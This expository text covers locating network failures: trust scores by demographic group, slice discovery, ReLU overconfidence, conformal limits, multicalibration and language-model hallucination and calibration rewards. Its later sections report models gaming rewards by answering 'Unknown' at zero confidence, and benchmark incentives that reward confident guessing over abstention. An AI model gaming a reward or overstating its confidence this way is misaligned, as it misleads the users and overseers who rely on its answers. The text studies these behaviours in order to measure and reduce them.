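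## Finding the kinds of input on which a network fails

A network's accuracy shows how reliable it is on inputs like those tested, but the network may be far less reliable on others. People who ask where a network fails may mean a class or a pair of classes, such as dogs that the network classifies as cats, which the trust spectrum and the trust matrix cover. They may mean a group of inputs that someone can describe, such as photographs taken at night or loan applicants over 50. Or they may mean a region of the input space, such as everything far from the training data, whether or not the region has a name.

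Good average results on a class can hide bad results on a group within it. If a network recognises 92% of dogs photographed by day and 50% of those photographed at night, and one dog photograph in twenty was taken at night, its accuracy on dogs is still about 90%.

### Trust scores by age, education and gender

Wong, Hryniowski and Wang (2020), in *Insights into Fairness through Trust*, applied their trust scores to groups of people. They used records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, each with 23 variables. They trained a network with four hidden layers of ten neurons each on balanced data to predict whether a client would default on a payment. They then averaged question-answer trust within each demographic group instead of each class, and called the result a demographic trust spectrum.

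The network had an accuracy of 0.709 and a NetTrustScore of 0.618. Its right answers averaged 0.734 and its wrong ones 0.335, and Wong and colleagues conclude from this difference that the network is quite overconfident. The numbers don't support that. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so wrong answers can't average more than 0.5 however well calibrated the network is. A score of 0.335 means a mean confidence of 0.665 in wrong answers, and the mean confidence over all answers is

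0.709 × 0.734 + 0.291 × 0.665 = 0.714,

which is almost exactly the accuracy. The network may still be overconfident about some clients and underconfident about others, but it isn't overconfident on average.

The trust matrix shows that the network was more confident when it predicted "payment default" than when it predicted "no default", whether it was right or wrong. A rule that sends low-confidence answers to a person is therefore less likely to help clients wrongly labelled as defaulters.

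Trust in the network's predictions was similar for men and women. It was 2% lower for clients with a high school education than for those with a graduate degree, and 3.6% lower for clients aged 50 and over than for those in their twenties. It was also noticeably low for clients in their thirties. Wong and colleagues call the gender result fair and the gaps by education and age possible biases. They suggest that the data may lack a variable that matters for clients with a high school education.

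### Unfairness, difficulty or noise?

Chance could produce gaps of this size in small groups. The paper gives no group sizes or error margins, but its published averages imply that the scores have a standard deviation of at most about 0.31. If the age gap is 0.036 and the spread is the same in each group, the gap exceeds the 95% margin once each group has about 550 clients. A gap of 0.02 needs about 1,800 per group. With 30,000 records, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gaps, although the age gap is likely to be somewhat exaggerated because it is the largest of six comparisons between four age groups. The paper doesn't state whether the scores come from clients the network was trained on.

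A group can also have lower trust because its members are harder to predict, even if the network's confidence matches its accuracy for them. A calibrated answer with confidence c has an expected trust of c² + (1 − c)². If a calibrated network has a confidence of 0.75 for every client in their twenties and 0.71 for every client over 50, the groups score 0.625 and 0.588. That gap of 0.037 is about the size of the reported one.

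Equal trust doesn't establish fairness either. Suppose the network always answers with confidence 0.7 and makes 20 mistakes about 100 men and 20 about 100 women. The two groups have the same trust. But if the network's mistakes about men are all approvals of people who later default, and its mistakes about women are all refusals of people who would have paid, only the women are disadvantaged.

A fairness test therefore has to compare each kind of error separately. One common measure, the equalized odds difference, is the larger of two gaps between groups: the gap in the share of defaulters the network catches and the gap in the share of reliable payers it wrongly flags. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan argue in *KAISEN* (2026) that the choice of measure should depend on the decision the model informs. For a model that warns of sepsis, they give priority to missed cases, because each hour of delay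 in treatment can lead to deaths.

Finding the cause of a gap is harder than measuring it. Roy and colleagues built artificial patient data in which they knew the cause, and used it to test a diagnostic. The diagnostic is meant to distinguish gaps caused by a model's reliance on stand-ins for group membership from gaps caused by the labels. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list of stand-in variables, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and it gave no warning of the error.

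### Searching for weak groups automatically

Slice discovery methods search for groups of inputs, called slices, that have many errors and share a property a person can describe. They don't need labels for these groups, which is useful because photographs, unlike a bank's client records, rarely come with labels for properties such as "taken at night". In chest X-rays, one such slice is patients with a collapsed lung who don't yet have a drain. Networks often miss these patients, who most need the diagnosis, because they learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the drains that doctors insert to treat them.

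Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present a method with three steps.

1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It does the same for text, and images and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. **Slice.** A statistical model assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Every group has its own typical embeddings, labels and predictions, and the program adjusts the groups to maximise

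   Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(embedding i | j) × P(label i | j)^γ × P(prediction i | j)^γ.

The larger γ is, the more the grouping depends on the kind of mistake rather than on how the images look.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. For dogs photographed at night, subtracting the average dog embedding should leave something close to the embedding of "night".

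The search needs images that the network hasn't trained on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so their mistakes there reveal little.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew which group of inputs the network handled poorly. It found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When the network had learned to rely on a misleading correlation, however, sorting the images into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's statistical model. For example, a network that has mostly seen birds against the sky will label empty skies "bird", so the cell for non-birds labelled "bird" fills with skies. A developer who looks through the photographs behind a dark cell of a trust matrix may find such a group without a search program.

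Newer methods recover known weak groups more often. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with networks that first predict concepts, such as the size of a bird, and then predict the class from those concepts. It sorts the network's errors into slices according to the predicted concepts, so the description of each slice comes from the network itself. The table shows the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching slice that belonged to the known weak group.

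| Data | Known weak groups | k-means clustering | Domino | CB-SLICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | Two unusual pairs of digits | 0.08 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE needs concept labels and a network designed around them, which many developers don't have. These tests also measure how well a method recovers a flaw the researchers already knew about, not how many of the other slices it reports are real. *HiBug2* (2025) observes that error slices have no ground truth and aren't separate faults. Fixing one slice also improved the model on slices that shared some of the same properties.

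### How often the groups are real

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices lead people to true conclusions. They ran Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, on a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen students with machine learning experience each saw 12 slices, some of which were random samples of the network's errors. For each slice, the students wrote down the group of photographs on which they thought the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower.

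| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
| --- | --- |
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. All three students who saw the same slice agreed on its description in only a quarter of cases. Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the images in a slice. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall.

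Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how the methods choose images. If a network misses 20 of 200 stop signs in snow, its 10% error rate there may be no worse than usual, but a program that looks for similar errors can still collect those 20 photographs into a slice. Everyone who sees the slice will describe it as snow, and that description will misidentify where the network fails. The remedy is to test the description on new photographs of stop signs in snow, including the ones the network gets right.

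### Test cases and false discoveries

Suppose a network has an overall error rate of 10%, and a tester wants to find regions where it is 20%. By the usual normal approximation, a test that wrongly flags a sound region 5% of the time and catches a weak one 80% of the time needs

n = ((1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / 0.1)² ≈ 69

test cases in that region. If the region contains 1% of all inputs, the tester has to label about 6,900 random inputs to get them. The trust matrix has the same problem with its thinly filled cells.

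Suppose the tester searches 500 separate regions, of which 10 are weak. On average, the test will flag 8 of the 10 weak regions and 5% of the 490 sound ones (about 24), so three quarters of the flagged regions will be false discoveries. These will also look convincing, because the test only flags regions where the observed error rate is about 16% or more.

| Procedure | Test cases | Weak regions found | Sound regions flagged |
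| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test every region once, at the 5% level | 34,500 | 8 | 24.5 |
| The same, then retest flagged regions on new cases | 36,700 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Test every region once, at the 0.01% level | 105,500 | 8 | 0.05 |

If the tester can collect new cases from a chosen region, retesting removes most of the false discoveries with little extra work. It also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate there, because the tester did not use the new cases to select the region.

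The number of groups grows quickly when testers combine properties. Ten yes-or-no properties define 20 groups on their own, 180 in pairs and 960 in threes. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for this kind of analysis, therefore lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many properties to combine. *SubROC* (2025) searches one half of the data and tests what it finds on the other half. It compares each group with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, then corrects for the number of groups tested. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes Slice Finder, which starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. This suits searches where the number of tests isn't known in advance.

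Such safeguards also hide real weaknesses. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested a procedure called JANUS on the errors of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. JANUS shuffles the properties of the test questions to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance, then checks the surviving patterns on held-out questions. It confirmed six patterns on 160 artificial questions and none on samples from two public benchmarks. The largest of the six was an error rate of 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups, compared with 7.5% on the others.

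Simulations by Repantis and colleagues show that that second result rules out little. With samples of 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points for JANUS to detect it in 80% of simulations. JANUS also reported patterns that weren't real. In simulations of the benchmark with 41 candidate properties and no real pattern, it picked out at least one pattern 23% of the time, and 8.5% of the time it still confirmed one after the held-out check. A standard correction for multiple tests reduced this to 1.4%.

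Other results also show that gaps are hard to detect in small groups. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a fairness audit certified an artificial gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's outcomes must be before they count as evidence. In a simplified version, if a network refuses half of all applicants, refusing all four members of a group isn't significant at the 5% level, because this would happen by chance one time in 16. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, even 28 refusals out of 28 aren't enough. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such groups as unresolved and looking instead at which features the system uses and how it reaches its decisions.

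### High confidence far from the training data

Every method so far needs labelled test cases from the region where the network fails. Far from the training data there may be no such cases, but the network's confidence can still be high. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this about confidence for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of neuron that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For almost any input x and any ε above zero, the network gives some multiple αx a confidence of at least 1 − ε.

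1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region, the logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a.
2. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one that it has left. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually stays in a single region for good.
3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, one logit pulls away from all the others without limit, and its softmax share approaches 1.

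The only condition is that no two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider very mild.

For example, suppose a network has one input, x, and in its outermost region the logit is 2x for "cat" and x + 3 for "dog", a difference of x − 3. The confidence in "cat" is 0.88 at x = 5 and 0.999 at x = 10, and at x = 20 it differs from 1 by less than one part in ten million. If all the training animals had x below 5, the training data don't justify this certainty. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent it, because dividing the logits by 2 only means that the network reaches the same confidence where the difference is twice as large.

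Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then set any out-of-range pixel to the nearest valid value. They also tested a training method, ACET, that searches for confident predictions near noise images and penalises them.

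| Training data | Median factor, ordinary network | Valid images with confidence above 95%, ordinary network | The same, with ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET helped most with images very unlike the training data. It cut the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but left it at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. The theorem also applies to a network trained with ACET, because the network still uses ReLUs.

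Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can prevent high confidence far from the training data. They show that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal confidence to every class far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a smaller change, which adds an extra class to a ReLU network, and proves that this class outweighs all the original ones far from the training data.

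### How well the data cover an input

A user can also ignore the network and ask whether the training data justify any prediction for a given input. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) separates two reasons for doubt. The data may contain too few examples like the input, or the input may lie in an uncertain region, where similar examples have different outcomes. The paper assigns a probability to each, P_o for poor representation and P_u for uncertainty, and combines them in two ways. The strong distrust measure is the probability that both problems apply, and the weak one is the probability that at least one does. If the two are independent,

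strong distrust = P_o × P_u

weak distrust = P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u.

| Loan applicant | P_o | P_u | Strong distrust | Weak distrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 85, when few in the data are over 70 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Aged 30, with similar people who often default and often pay | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Aged 85, with an unusual and mixed record | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

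A high strong score is a good reason to reject a prediction, while the weak score is better for deciding which cases to review. The nearest-neighbour trust score doesn't detect poor representation, because it is only a ratio of distances. Both distrust measures depend on how the developer estimates P_o and P_u, which the definitions don't specify.

### When the inputs change

Inputs in real use usually differ from the test set in more ordinary ways than noise images do, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera is used in fog. Researchers call this distribution shift, and older studies consistently found that it worsens calibration as well as accuracy.

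Newer image classifiers stay better calibrated than older ones as images shift away from familiar ones. Hekler and colleagues found in 2025 that older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the shift grew, under both artificial corruption and real-world shift. Newer networks moved only slightly towards overconfidence, and their calibration error was lower under real-world shift than on familiar images.

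This can happen because these networks start out underconfident. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and a mean confidence of 77% on familiar photographs. On unfamiliar ones, its accuracy falls to 70% and its mean confidence to 68%. The gap between accuracy and confidence shrinks from 9 points to 2, although the network makes more than twice as many errors. Its mean confidence is now a fair guide to how often it is right, but a user who acts on every answer is worse off than with familiar photographs.

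A developer can watch for shift by regularly testing the network on new labelled cases, but it is difficult to decide when to raise an alarm. Roy and colleagues simulated a monitor that adds up changes in the gap between patient groups and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. False alarms and missed shifts depended far more on which random set of patients the monitor followed than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set of patients did not carry over to another.

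### Guarantees for every input, or for every group

Ideally, a user would get a guarantee for their specific input. Statisticians have studied such guarantees for prediction intervals, such as "your blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 points". Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds on average. A developer trains a model on half of the data, measures its errors on the other half, and makes the interval just wide enough to cover 95% of those errors, with a small correction. If a new patient comes from the same population, their interval contains the true value with at least 95% probability, whatever the distribution of the data.

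Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that prediction intervals can be right 95% of the time on average and still never be right for patients under 25. Vovk had already shown, as had Lei and Wasserman, that without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee intervals that are right 95% of the time for every individual input. A method with that guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of occurring twice, because outcomes could behave differently at exactly that input, and data from nearby inputs can't rule this out.

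Barber and colleagues ask whether it helps to require 95% coverage only for groups that make up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method achieves this by using intervals that fail for at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if every failure falls in the same tenth, the failure rate there is at most 5%. But intervals with 99.5% coverage can be much wider than intervals with 95%. Their main theorem shows that, for continuous inputs, no method can do much better than this crude one, because the requirement also covers arbitrary groups of patients with nothing in common.

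These theorems concern intervals for numbers, but *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating an average outcome at a single input. If the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, that average is the chance that the network is right about this input. A trust score for a single new answer can still be a useful estimate, but a guarantee for it requires assumptions, such as that similar inputs have similar outcomes.

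Guarantees become possible when the developer restricts the groups. The simplest way is to fix a list in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and calibrate each group separately. Barber and colleagues also allow infinite families of groups, as long as the family isn't too complex. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. For balls, which contain everything within some distance of a centre, the VC dimension is one more than the number of input dimensions. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of examples, they prove that no method improves on the crude method under a slightly stronger form of the guarantee. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so a useful guarantee over all balls of similar photographs needs more than about 75,000 examples. Measuring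 similarity with a few hundred features instead of raw pixels lowers the number of examples needed.

### Calibration across many groups

Multicalibration requires a network's confidence to be approximately calibrated within every group in a collection the developer chooses, and the groups may overlap. Suppose a network gives confidence 0.8 to 1,000 answers, 800 about photographs taken by day and 200 about photographs taken at night. If 680 of the day answers and 120 of the night answers are right, the network is calibrated overall, since 800 of 1,000 are right. It isn't multicalibrated across day and night, because 85% of the day answers are right but only 60% of the night answers are. Changing the confidence to 0.85 for the day answers and 0.60 for the night answers corrects this without changing any answer.

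*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that multicalibration is possible for any collection of sufficiently large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), reducing the average calibration error to ε takes a number of examples proportional to about 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For multicalibration, the number is proportional to about 1/ε³, unless the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples for ordinary calibration and about eight times as many for multicalibration.

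Multicalibration would help explain the gaps in the credit-default study. If confidence matched the true rates within each age group, lower trust for clients over 50 would mean that their payments are harder to predict from the available variables, and a developer could look for better variables. Multicalibration wouldn't ensure that the network wrongly refuses equal shares of each group, and it wouldn't protect groups that nobody chose to check. Checking it also takes a lot of data. Four age groups, four levels of education and two genders make 32 combinations. With ten levels of confidence in each combination and 100 clients at each level, enough for a margin of about 10 percentage points, the check would need 32,000 clients, more than the whole dataset contains.

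## Scoring confident errors in language models

Trust matrices and multicalibration tests suit networks that choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model instead writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a user asks for someone's birthday, it can reply "7 March", "03-07", "some time in spring" or "I don't know". Researchers call a language model's plausible but false statements hallucinations.

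Free-text answers don't give the trust matrix a fixed set of columns, because almost every wrong answer can be a new one. A tester can still group questions by subject, but each question then has only three possible results: right, wrong or no answer.

Question-answer trust still works for language models if the tester can determine whether each answer is correct and how confident the model is in it, though both are harder to establish. A program that compares strings would mark "7 March" wrong if the stored answer is "03-07", so testers often use another language model as the grader. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), such graders favour long answers and often miss subtle errors in fluent ones. Grading mistakes distort the trust score most when the model's confidence is high. If a grader accepts a wrong answer that the model gave with confidence 0.95, question-answer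 trust rises from 0.05 to 0.95, compared with a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 at confidence 0.55.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

Language models compute a softmax over the possible next tokens, so a tester with access to these probabilities can measure confidence by averaging them over the tokens of the answer. This understates confidence when an answer can be worded in several ways, because the probability is split between the wordings. If a model gives "7 March" a probability of 0.5 and "March 7" 0.4, neither figure reflects the 0.9 it gives the date in total. Writing out the reasoning first can inflate the score, because the reasoning usually reaches an answer that the model then repeats with high probability, whether or not it is right.

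A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the model generates the number as text, and only training can make it match the real success rate.

The last method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model without the relevant knowledge tends to give arbitrary answers that contradict each other. Repeating the question takes more computation, and it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

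In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues compared the first two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The training questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers deleted one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also includes a classifier, a second language model that they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

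| Source of confidence | AUC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUC, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated number | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The stated confidence ranked answers no better than chance. Token probabilities ranked them best but were far too high. The classifier was well calibrated on HotpotQA but much less so on other datasets.

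For agreement there are results on leading models from late 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer each of the 4,326 short factual questions in a set called SimpleQA twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. Their published scores imply these shares of right and wrong answers:

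| Model | One answer: right | One answer: wrong | Agreement required: right | Agreement required: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors and a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. It also removed 8% to 27% of the right answers. More than a third of Claude Opus 4.5's remaining answers were wrong, so agreement is far from proof that an answer is correct.

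### Penalising errors but not abstention

A user may prefer "I don't know" to a guess, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does. A scoring scheme can express this through a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t).

The average score for answering is above zero exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering with a 0.8 chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while answering with a 0.6 chance loses 0.6.

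| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no cost) | t = 0.5 (cost 1) | t = 0.75 (cost 3) | t = 0.9 (cost 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |

A single threshold tests only one decision. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that combining many thresholds gives a proper score for the confidence itself. Suppose a model states confidence c, and a program treats this as a decision to answer at every threshold below c and abstain at the rest. Giving each threshold the weight 2(1 − t) and adding up the points yields

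right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

This score is one point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness, which is the penalty used in the Brier score. Penalising guesses is therefore closely related to rewarding honest confidence.

### Does the grading cause the guessing?

Most benchmarks implicitly set t, the confidence threshold for answering, to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why hallucinations persist. In their account, pretraining on a large body of text can't teach a model facts that have no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers choose between models by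 their accuracy on benchmarks, where a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

The agreement check illustrates the incentive. It lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues also tried stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The check then improved every model's score at every penalty they tested.

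Stating the rule also changed how often the models answered. When Claude Opus 4.5 was told that only right answers earned credit, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, only because it guessed more often. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) raises this as a general problem for evaluation, since a change in accuracy under new incentives can come from a greater or lesser willingness to answer rather than a change in ability. But the models didn't adjust enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

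Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that incentives are the wrong explanation for hallucination. They argue that the transformer, the design behind these models, only continues patterns in text and has no internal measure of what it knows, so better scoring could teach a model to write "I don't know" but not when to write it. In their view, only an outside system that checks claims against a trusted database can prevent hallucination.

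*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names and allowed the answer "NA". The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. A model could do well on this test by always answering "NA", but GPT-5 made up answers for only 2.5% of the invented names and still attempted about 93% of the questions in SimpleQA. It must therefore have had some signal that separated invented species from real subjects, although its 44% error rate on SimpleQA shows that the signal is weak on harder questions.

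Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't measure how much each contributes, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. Training on human ratings may also contribute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The two claims are compatible because the proof counts any output other than the true answer as a hallucination, which would include an abstention.

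Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows one in a test may still make poor choices about whether to answer when nobody has told it how serious an error would be.

### Benchmarks that subtract points

Benchmarks that penalise errors have become more prominent since 2025. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis added a test of recalling facts without guessing to its main index of models. The firm's AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis later gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 44 on that older question set.

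The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it is right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Other penalties would change their scores as follows, if each model kept giving the same answers:

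| Model | No cost for errors | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

The ranking changes when the penalty for a wrong answer is about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.35. Someone who wants a list of ideas to check might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

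Hallucination rates are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all answers that weren't right, including abstentions. By this measure, Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of about 69%, although it is wrong on only 22% of questions. The lowest rate on the older question set was 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model that knows very little can still get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know. Developers' published rates can also change with the method. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day the model launched.

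### Training for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues put a proper score into the training itself. Their method, RLCR, has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. The reward is

R = r − (q − r)²,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 loses 0.81. If the chance of being right is p, the best confidence is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model also has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right.

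Without the point for correctness, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), so an answer that is certainly wrong, given with confidence 0, would earn the maximum of 0. An image classifier can raise its trust score in the same way, by choosing a class that is almost certainly wrong and giving it very low confidence. Language models do learn to do this. Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with several rewards and measured its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

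| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the squared gap | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus the squared gap only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty makes the expected reward p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then gets a higher expected reward by giving up on such questions, for instance by answering "Unknown" with confidence 0. In the table, the hard questions had the largest relative drop in accuracy. A developer who wants to punish confident errors more severely therefore can't simply raise the penalty.

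Compared with ordinary training, RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUC of the stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% to 62.1%). Most of the gain came from the reward, since asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34.

On six unfamiliar datasets, the gain held for ranking, with an AUC of 0.68, but only partly for calibration. The calibration error was 0.21, less than half the 0.46 of ordinary training, but stated confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average. The model also assigned confidences that added up to more than 1 to contradictory answers, as if one city had a 70% chance of being a country's capital and another had a 60% chance.

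A model trained on mathematics problems showed a similar pattern, with a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. Giving the model worked examples of uncertainty analysis first reduced its calibration error on other subjects to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear how large the gains would be in the leading models.

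Later methods differ in what they reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that forcing confidence to match correctness can disrupt learning, and instead rewards higher confidence at points in the reasoning from which the model is more likely to succeed. This reward targets ranking more directly than calibration. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards "I don't know" and finds that a moderate reward can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

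Some new rewards share the linear trust score's flaw of favouring exaggerated confidence. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026), for example, adds a fixed multiple of the model's confidence to the reward when an answer is right and subtracts a fixed multiple when it is wrong.

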